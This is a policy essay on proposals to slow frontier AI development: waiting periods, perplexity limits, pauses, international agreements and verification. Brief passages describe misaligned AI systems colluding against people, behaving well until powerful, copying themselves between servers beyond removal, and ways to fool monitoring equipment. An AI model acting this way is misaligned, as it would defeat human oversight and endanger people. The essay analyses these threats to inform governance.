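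Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is substantial for the company that waits. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a developer that starts six weeks late has a model whose time horizon on any given date is about 23% shorter than it would have been. The effect on AI as a whole is smaller, because other companies can continue as before and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and methods while it waits.

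These delays also came while Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, according to METR's estimate for October. The estimate shows how much acceleration a delay has to offset, but it predates the pretraining delay, so it doesn't show that the delay failed.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's most specific proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would make a company wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Normally the company puts the new model to work on this at once, writing code and running experiments. If each model shortens the work on the next, the cycle can become too fast for people to check what is happening.

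*When AI builds itself* presents evidence that models are already speeding up this work. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output compared with having no AI, though the true figure was probably lower.

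Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Models are still less reliable at deciding what to do next. In 129 cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview suggested a better step 64% of the time, as judged by another Claude model. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

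These gains don't speed up overall progress by the same amount. Suppose AI does 80% of the work on a new model ten times faster, and people do the remaining 20% at the old speed. The whole job then goes about 3.6 times faster, and it could never go more than five times faster, however fast the AI became. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. That may be partly why METR put the overall acceleration at the company at only about twofold. METR couldn't establish whether safety work was keeping up. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Anthropic didn't let METR assess how much compute went to safety research and how much to capabilities.

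Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is starting with 14 days, though Amodei says the company may lengthen this. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure.

A waiting period is attractive because it matters more as research accelerates. If models did research ten times as fast as people do today, a 14-day wait would hold back a model that could have done 140 days of today's work. But the company would continue working during the wait with its previous model, which may be only slightly worse.

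Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of a waiting period using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two whose benefits Amodei had described in September. The estimates depend on the forecasting model, which nobody can test in advance, but the reason the effect is small does not depend on it. A company loses little by using its previous AI system for a few more weeks, as long as that system is nearly as good as the new one.

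Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had described Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, and now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He assumes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would total only 84 days, even if all research stopped during every wait.

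A company also has to decide what the wait covers. Anthropic's promise applies to research meant to make future models more capable, so safety research can use the new model immediately. Some projects, such as a better method for finding errors in training data, serve both purposes, and with no outside inspector, Anthropic's own staff will classify them. The rule restricts the use of a finished model, not the training of a new one, but its only purpose is to slow the creation of the next model.

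### Perplexity as a common measure

If companies are to slow down together, they need to know how far each of them has got. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that they compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

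perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model did as well as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which pretraining reduces.

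A limit on perplexity avoids two problems with other limits. A compute cap becomes weaker as methods improve, but a limit on perplexity would account for more efficient methods because they lower perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR staff member makes this point, calling perplexity much better than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency. And while a test of dangerous skills may come too late, developers can watch the loss fall throughout a training run and forecast it fairly well from smaller runs. In principle, a company could stop exactly at an agreed value.

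Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although he recognised that they would help competitors. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI code that the models hadn't seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, six months bring as much improvement as three and a half years did before. The cause could be larger training runs, better data, or AI doing more of the research, and the trend alone doesn't show which.

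According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), Anthropic's chief scientific officer, Jared Kaplan, objected that perplexity doesn't track the full range of a model's abilities well, that developers can game it, and that it could push them to focus on post-training. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures. It later shared information about its own perplexity scores, and Amodei welcomed OpenAI's release as a step towards a common measure.

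O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 40. If one splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their losses per token are 2.0 and 1.6, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 5.0. This problem is easy to solve, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.4 for both models.

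The choice of text is harder. Other companies can't test their models on OpenAI's private code, and if everyone had the test text, someone could train on it. A trusted third party would have to keep the text secret and run the tests.

Kaplan's worry about post-training is more serious. Two companies could start from base models with the same perplexity, and one could then train its model far more intensively to carry out long tasks by itself. O'Shei makes the related point that perplexity doesn't show what an agent will do once it has access to real accounts. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore encourage companies to put more effort into post-training, which perplexity doesn't measure. Pachocki's complaint about the alternative, ordinary benchmarks, is also fair, since they are open to interpretation and companies game them too. Perplexity seems best suited to deciding when a model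 needs closer inspection, and tests of dangerous skills to deciding whether work may continue.

The two companies also disagree about where to stop. Pachocki wants a limit on how capable future models may become, and O'Shei describes his plan as making further scaling depend on tests of safety and control, which amounts to a pause triggered by a measurement. Anthropic's waiting period has no such stopping point, and Amodei continues to reject a pause, so a company can support a common measure without agreeing to stop at any particular level.

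### The overhang objection

During a pause in training, factories may keep producing chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. The potential that builds up this way is called an overhang. When the pause ends, developers can use all of it at once, so the next model may be a much larger jump than people are used to.

The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. With training compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, developers' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. If a new model comes out every four months, each would normally have about 2.5 times the effective compute of the last. The table shows the effect of a one-year halt to large training runs.

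| What happens to chips and methods during the year | First model afterwards, compared with the last one before | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Both grow as usual | 15 times the effective compute | None |
| Both grow at half speed | About 4 times | Six months |
| Both stop growing | No jump | One year |

In the worst case, a year-long pause is followed by all of the postponed progress at once. Such a jump is dangerous because people learn to defend themselves by dealing with weaker systems first. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that defences can grow gradually if weak models spread first, but that the situation is much tougher if the first model to spread is very strong. He was discussing limits on who has access to AI, but the point applies to pauses too.

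Cotra doubts that gradual exposure would be enough, because defenders would rely increasingly on AI systems. If those systems were misaligned and collectively very powerful, they might cooperate against people. Practice with weak models helps defenders prepare for criminals who use stronger ones, but it helps less with systems that behave well until they are powerful enough to misbehave.

Supporters of a pause can also reduce the overhang. The first row of the table is unlikely, because researchers need large experiments to develop many of their methods, and investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could train bigger models on them. Demand for chips wouldn't disappear, since customers would still want to run existing models. To get close to the last row, governments would also have to restrict chips and research, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

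They could also end the pause gradually. If developers may use the accumulated chips and methods only in steps of the usual size and at the usual intervals, there is no jump and the one-year delay becomes permanent. But this turns the pause into a compute cap that a regulator raises on a schedule, so someone has to keep enforcing it after the year ends. Companies with idle chips would press hard for larger steps.

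Overhang also affects how many copies of a model can run after training. If a pause delays the first model able to do AI research by itself but doesn't slow chip production, there will be enough chips to run far more copies of that model at once when it arrives. Self-improvement could then start later but proceed faster.

The objection is therefore strong against a long pause that stops only large training runs. The 2023 letter proposed roughly this, though for a shorter time. The objection has little force against the delays of 2026, because at the same growth rates, Anthropic's six-week delay let developers accumulate a factor of about 1.4, less than the usual difference between one model and the next.

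### Competition, investors and antitrust law

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Pachocki told *MIT Technology Review* that laboratories want to slow down, but that any company that does so alone risks handing control of the technology to one that doesn't. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

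Suppose that each company values a joint slowdown at 4, a race at 2, and slowing down while a rival races at 0. If racing while the rival slows down is worth 5, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, and only penalties can change that. If it is worth only 3, because the winner would also suffer from an accident, each company prefers to slow down as long as its rival does. Favaro and Clark's account of what Anthropic would do fits the second case, where reliable verification might be enough to sustain a slowdown.

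Even then, developers need very high trust in each other. With these numbers, slowing down is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else will slow down is above two thirds. If a company has four rivals and gives each an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four will is only 66%, which isn't quite enough. A developer that openly opposes slowing down makes that chance much lower.

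Investors have been less of an obstacle than one might expect. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, less than two weeks before it announced its delay. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. One morning's price is weak evidence, and the concessions were small. Investors might react differently if a 90-day wait let a competitor release a better model first.

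Slowing down might suit some companies commercially. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, the companies' interest in slowing down is more credible in the short term but less dependable, because it could end as soon as a larger model looked profitable again. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. This gives the directors some legal room to accept a loss for safety, but doesn't oblige them to slow down.

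Antitrust law is a bigger problem for a joint pause than for a company that pauses alone. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could easily include an agreement to delay new products. In 1969 the American government sued the major carmakers for agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for a similar agreement about cleaning diesel exhaust. An AI pause would differ from these cases in delaying a technology that might harm the public rather than one that would protect it.

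American courts may not give much weight to that difference. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that an association can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is dangerous. AI companies could reply that a pause is a safety standard and not a way to raise prices, but few would want to test this in court.

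There are safer ways to coordinate. Each company can decide on its own to slow down and publish what it has done, as Anthropic did, and as OpenAI did with its perplexity scores. Competitors may also jointly ask the government to restrict them all, because the law protects lobbying. *Pacing the Frontier* is roughly such a request. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and Congress could pass an exemption. If companies set a voluntary pace by agreement, they will therefore probably need government approval. Governments can also make the pace compulsory.

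In California, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December. It would take effect in April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These developers could use only a certain percentage of their compute for frontier research, including experiments and AI agents. For a set period after last changing a frontier model's weights, they also couldn't use that model to automate research on new ones.

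Unlike a cap on single training runs, the compute limit would cover trial runs and experiments, which use most research compute. But because the limit is a percentage, a company that buys twice as many chips would be allowed to do twice as much research. The waiting period would restart if a developer retrained the model to fix a fault found during it, so a developer in a hurry would have a reason to leave small faults unfixed.

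Lifland and colleagues hope the bill would slow AI development enough to give governments time to arrange something more durable. It would partly solve the problem of trust between American companies, since each would know the others faced the same rule. But it would do little to slow developers in China. One of Amodei's main reasons for rejecting a full stop is his fear that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first.

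## Agreements between rival states

The most common objection to limiting the creation of AI systems is that a country that stops will fall behind one that doesn't, and Amodei's fear is a version of it. He made the case most forcefully in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, months before he proposed a speed limit. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't follow it, others soon will. If every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He couldn't see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because AI is worth so much to an economy or an army and a deal would be so hard to enforce.

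Two governments that fear superintelligence could race to build it as hard as two that don't. Suppose the American and Chinese governments both believe superintelligence could kill everyone, and both would prefer that nobody built it. Each might still try to build it first if it expects the other to build it anyway.

Supporters of limits mostly accept that rivals would catch up with a country that paused alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, a third developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. It concludes that an agreement has to be global. Amodei instead wanted democracies to deny authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment, then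 use the resulting lead of a few years to build AI more carefully. By September he was also calling for talks with China, so he seems to have become a little less pessimistic about agreement.

### The race as a game

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models two countries that each choose whether to pause or advance AI development. In his example, each country values survival at 1 and full control over advanced AI at 4. They share control equally unless only one of them advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

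If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances while the other pauses gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The table gives country A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A does better by advancing, whatever B does. If B holds back, advancing gets A 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if B advances, it gets A 1.0 instead of 0.6. B faces the same payoffs, so both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both held back.

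Mutual restraint could be stable if both countries thought a single developer was more dangerous. In the example, one developer is only half as dangerous as two, but someone who expects superintelligence to escape its builder's control might put the risk at 40% in both cases. Cheating on a pause would then be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, less than the 2.5 from keeping to it, so neither country would want to cheat if it trusted the other to pause. This is true whenever the risk from a single developer is above 34%. Evidence about how dangerous AI is can therefore help an agreement as much as inspections can.

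A high enough chance of detection would also deter cheating. Suppose a country that discovers cheating in time resumes its own AI development, which leaves both sides with the race payoff of 1.0. Cheating is then no better than cooperating if the chance of discovery is at least 32%, because at 32% the expected payoff from cheating is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5. This partly answers Amodei's point about enforcement, because no world authority has to punish the cheat, who loses out when the other side resumes development.

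However, the threat to resume is believable only if the honest country prefers a race to continuing to wait. It does in this example, where a race is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. If a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, it would be worth −0.2, so the honest country would rather keep waiting and its rival could cheat without fear. Leaders who are terrified of a race therefore have a strong reason to sign an agreement, but would struggle to enforce it by threatening to resume.

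### Why a pause gets harder to maintain

Gan then asks how much time a country has to respond to cheating. He assumes that one country leads the other by six months. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means learning from the leader, for example by reading its publications or copying its methods. Diffusion is faster when the gap is wider, because the follower has more to learn.

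If the leader halts, the follower soon runs out of things to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the follower needs this long to catch up:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is how many times faster diffusion is than the follower's own research when the leader halts. If δ is 13.2% and u is 3.9, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, the same gap and catch-up time imply that about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

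A leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing first place, which is longer than the race objection suggests. But Gan also finds support for the objection. In his simulations, a domestic ceiling on monthly risk cuts the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored. When he includes the racing follower, the same ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most at the end, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up.

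In a mutual pause, both countries stop improving capabilities but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. The follower might still advance in secret. Both countries pay for monitoring, which uncovers cheating at random times, at an average rate that depends on how much they spend:

chance of catching a cheat in time = 1 − e^(−rate × response window)

The response window is the time the honest country has to discover cheating and resume work. At the start it is 12 months, and a rate of 0.0319 detections a month gives the required 32% chance of detection. Monitoring this light would let a secret project run for 31 months on average before anyone found it, and most attempts to cheat would succeed. The follower stays honest only because cheating isn't quite worth the risk, which may be too little protection for anyone who thinks a single successful attempt could be fatal.

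The window shrinks because the countries keep installing chips during the pause. This overhang, which makes ending a pause risky, also makes cheating easier. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root. After two years, a cheat would have 16 times as much computing power and do research four times as fast, while the leader it has to overtake hasn't advanced.

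| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

In the example, a race is worth 1.0 to each country, so neither will accept an agreement worth less than that. The agreement's value falls to 1.0 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would prefer a race to the agreement.

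### What 18.9 months means

Gan chose the values of survival and control for illustration, and he writes that no evidence guides them. He also chose the cost of monitoring, which greatly affects the result. The figure therefore isn't a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The table shows how changing one assumption shifts the date.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
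|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The honest country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| The countries are equals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equals, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

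Gan also treats being overtaken as a strategic disaster in itself. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause passes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first once it restarts. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, for example in a war.

The trend Gan finds is more reliable than the date, because cheating takes less and less time as long as computing power grows during a pause, whatever values the governments have. A treaty that also limited chip production, as the MIRI draft allows, would slow this trend, and freezing the chip supply would more or less stop it. Gan doesn't model limits on chips because he assumes computing power grows regardless of what the countries agree.

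Gan's result is a problem for long pauses that do not restrict chip production. His main example, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. With his baseline numbers, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth less for the pause to last through its second year, and even less in later years, unless the gain from cooperating grew.

How much a pause reduces risk is equally uncertain. In Gan's simulations, the global risk is 80% in a full race and 7% after a two-year mutual pause, but only if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If the second country continues anyway, the risk after the same pause is 79%.

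### Checking that a rival has stopped

Negotiators worry most about breakout, a violation that lets one side overtake its rival before the rival can respond. How hard it would be for inspectors to find a secret project depends partly on its size. Training a model with as much compute as GPT-6 Astra in 6.9 months would take about 150,000 H100 chips running at 35% of their peak speed. The chips would use around 170 megawatts, as much as roughly 130,000 American homes. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the same result would take about 50,000 chips after one year and 17,000 after two.

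A larger site would be hard to hide from satellites, grid operators and chip suppliers, but one with 17,000 chips could fit into an ordinary-looking industrial building. Inspectors would have to find it through records of where the chips went or through someone who worked there.

| Part of verification | What it would involve | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Following new chips from the factory, and finding those already sold | A few manufacturers, and American export rules that require checks on some customers, but no international register |
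| Declared data centres | Gathering every large cluster in sites that inspectors can visit | Most AI computing power is already in relatively few large sites, but countries don't have to declare them to rivals |
| Inspections | Checking whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | Prototype tools, but no international inspectors |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Letting people who know of a secret project report it safely | Some national and state laws, but no protection for reports to another country's inspectors |

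The MIRI drafters would first find existing chips by combining supply records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work and data on electricity use. Inspectors could also demand short-notice visits to suspicious sites. For new chips, *The Closing Window* suggests built-in location checks that owners can't switch off, so that a chip works only if its location can be verified. It also recommends that governments discourage chip sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power instead, which would keep the chips in fewer places.

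Telling training apart from ordinary use is the least developed part of verification, since the tools built into chips can't yet be relied on against a hostile state. Until they can, inspectors inside the data centres could use cameras to check whether anyone had tampered with the chips. Two countries that trusted no other method could each switch off their chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it. This would be convincing but extremely expensive, because it would also stop people from using existing models.

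Whistleblowers matter because a large project needs many skilled people, and any of them could reveal it. A 2025 California law protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious risks. But an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret military project would probably face prosecution for espionage in either the United States or China. A treaty could require its members to protect such people, though an engineer in an authoritarian state seems unlikely to rely on that promise.

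Military data centres would be the most difficult places to inspect, because each side would want to inspect the other's without opening its own. The American and Soviet governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties, so deep mistrust doesn't make inspections impossible. But monitoring can also expose secrets. Gan counts only the resources that countries spend on monitoring and leaves out this harm. If the harm were as large as the resources spent, there would be no agreement in his example.

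### How governments could lose the option

Some of the conditions that make verification possible may not last. Peter Barnett of MIRI argues in *The Closing Window* that even governments with no wish to restrain AI today should make sure they could do so later. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

- **Almost impossible to reverse:** better algorithms, new methods that need far less compute, and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, especially one that can survive without human help.
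- **Difficult to reverse:** chips spreading to places that nobody tracks, more countries making advanced chips, training across many small sites, failed limits on research, society's dependence on AI, and a less favourable balance of power between states.
- **Reversible:** ways to fool the monitoring equipment, lobbying by AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections, and a lack of willingness to punish violations.

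Untracked chips are more dangerous if developers can combine small clusters, and better algorithms make every untracked chip more useful. An autonomous model that could copy itself between servers might be nearly impossible to remove. Barnett cites extreme responses discussed in a RAND report, such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and he thinks even these might fail.

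His main reason for acting early is that nobody will know when it has become too late. For example, no one can say how many missing chips are too many. He therefore recommends measures that would not stop anyone from building AI: tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated, developing monitoring tools, requiring companies to report on their models' abilities, and opening talks with China.

This argument is persuasive for measures that are useful anyway. A government that never wants a pause might still want to know where its most advanced chips are and what its companies' models can do. Keeping chipmaking concentrated is more questionable because it relies mainly on export controls, which encourage China to make its own chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November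 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could buy under licence because China was trying to build its own supply. Bessent thought the Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, the controls preserve the option of restraint for now, but they also give China a reason to distrust any American proposal to make the concentration permanent.

### How an agreement would end

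Countries will hesitate to join an agreement if they don't know how they would get out. Finke surveyed eight sets of arms and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of their exit rules cover a country that wants to leave early. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the major naval powers limited the size of warships they hadn't yet built. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired two years later.

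Finke judges ways to relax a compute cap by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when a condition has been met, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether they have worked before. No option does well on all four. A fixed date has no connection with safety and would let companies spend the final months preparing to race. The absence of serious AI accidents would be weak evidence that stronger systems were safe, and someone who wanted to prolong the cap could deliberately cause an accident. If relaxing the cap depended on a joint international AI project, a country whose participation was essential could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

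Progress in safety research is the most relevant condition but the hardest to define. Countries could ask experts to estimate the risk of human extinction, but a government might not want to give a committee that much power. Countries could also set narrower tasks, such as building a capable model that professional testers can't provoke into harmful answers, or one whose outputs researchers can fully explain. Finke considers none of these sufficient by itself.

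Finke therefore suggests deciding the conditions for relaxing the limit later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider started building one to catch up, a member that gave notice then would be free of the limit in time to stay ahead.

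A fixed term avoids making countries agree now on a question that nobody can answer. However, extending it requires agreement, so a government that wants to resume development can reject every proposal and wait for the term to end. Making extensions automatic unless most members objected would remove the incentive to reject proposals, but fewer countries would sign.

Five years is also a long pause by the standards of Gan's example. There, a pause of less than a year would need hardly any monitoring, because the leader would resume work before a cheating follower could catch up. The later years would need more. An agreement reviewed every year, with stricter inspections at each renewal, would fit his results better than one with a single decision after five years. However, more frequent reviews would give companies more opportunities to lobby for an end to the agreement.

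### Who controls the controllers

An authority able to stop anyone from building superintelligence would itself be very powerful. Amodei warned in January that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. The MIRI drafters concede that their treaty would create openings for authoritarian power, end the United States' lead in AI, and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections.

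Critics have much to object to in the treaty's form. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would run the agreement because a small group can change the rules quickly. Other countries would have to obey limits they had little part in setting. The council could impose sanctions on a state that refused and, if necessary, disrupt its AI development. Barnett accepts that this might require military force in extreme cases. A mistaken accusation could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent.

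Finke mentions another proposal, in which the members hold digital keys to each other's AI hardware and any member can stop the hardware by withholding its key. Withholding a key would work much faster than sanctions. But unless the keys affected only training, one government could also threaten another's hospitals, banks and armed forces once they depended on AI.

Supporters reply that the alternative could concentrate power even more. If a government or company won a race to superintelligence and managed to control it, others might be unable to resist. The MIRI drafters therefore believe that the risk of authoritarianism would be lower under their treaty than on the present course. They also point out that the rules would apply to specialised chips and a small field of research, and that people could keep using existing AI.

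The comparison with an uncontrolled race favours the supporters, but it doesn't justify every kind of surveillance. Counting chips in 100 large data centres is closer to inspecting chemical plants than to spying on citizens. Interviewing researchers about their ideas is more intrusive, and searching small businesses for a few dozen chips is more intrusive still. A long agreement would need more of this intrusive surveillance, because as algorithms improved, less hardware would be enough to break it. The surveillance objection is therefore fairly weak against a short pause but serious against one lasting decades. Designers could reduce the problem by using tools that reveal only whether a chip is training a model, and by letting outside courts review the council's decisions. However, the council's two most powerful members would be free to ignore a court.

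### Diplomacy in 2026

American and Chinese leaders have started to discuss AI risk, but not limits on what either country may build. At a summit in Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

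As *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows, the White House announced the talks as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council announced them as an "AI Dialogue". The White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so its name for the talks doesn't mean they cover systems far beyond human ability. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence will have to deal with this confusion.

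In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to the same report. The plans included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

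Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. Bessent announced the clearest result the next day, saying both presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military action by itself. He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major operations, which would be a much narrower promise. Both versions restrict how armed forces use AI but not which systems they build.

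The meeting also showed how far apart the two leaders' public positions are. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes Trump opposing global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Xi's position requires a country that is behind to give up relatively little, and it doesn't show that China would accept inspectors. The American government had tightened its chip controls only three days earlier.

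Wider international efforts are no closer to limiting the creation of AI systems. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The United States and China didn't sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

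An incident channel could still help a future agreement, because officials who already exchange warnings could also use it to ask about a suspicious data centre. Barnett suggests that the two countries tell each other where their main AI data centres are, which would be a more direct step towards verification and wouldn't require either country to stop anything. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariffs.

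## Why this option was worked out less than others

In 2015, a government that wanted to limit the creation of AI systems would have found little to work from, since the reviews of that decade dismissed the idea in a page or left it out. Ten years later, it could have started from MIRI's draft treaty. The reasons for the delay matter to anyone judging the option now, because the earlier lack of detailed proposals counts against it only if researchers studied limits closely and found them hopeless.

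### What was missing before 2023

An option can be underdeveloped in that few people write about it, funders spend little on it, nobody drafts rules a legislature could pass, or nobody tests the methods inspectors would use.

The evidence that this option was worked out less is strongest for written work. In late 2023, months after the open letter calling for a pause, Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* had only three short entries on pauses and moratoria, with four of its roughly 800 notes. It listed eleven proposals for international AI research projects. This comparison slightly understates the work on limiting new systems, since licensing and compute caps have their own entries, but it suggests where people had put their effort.

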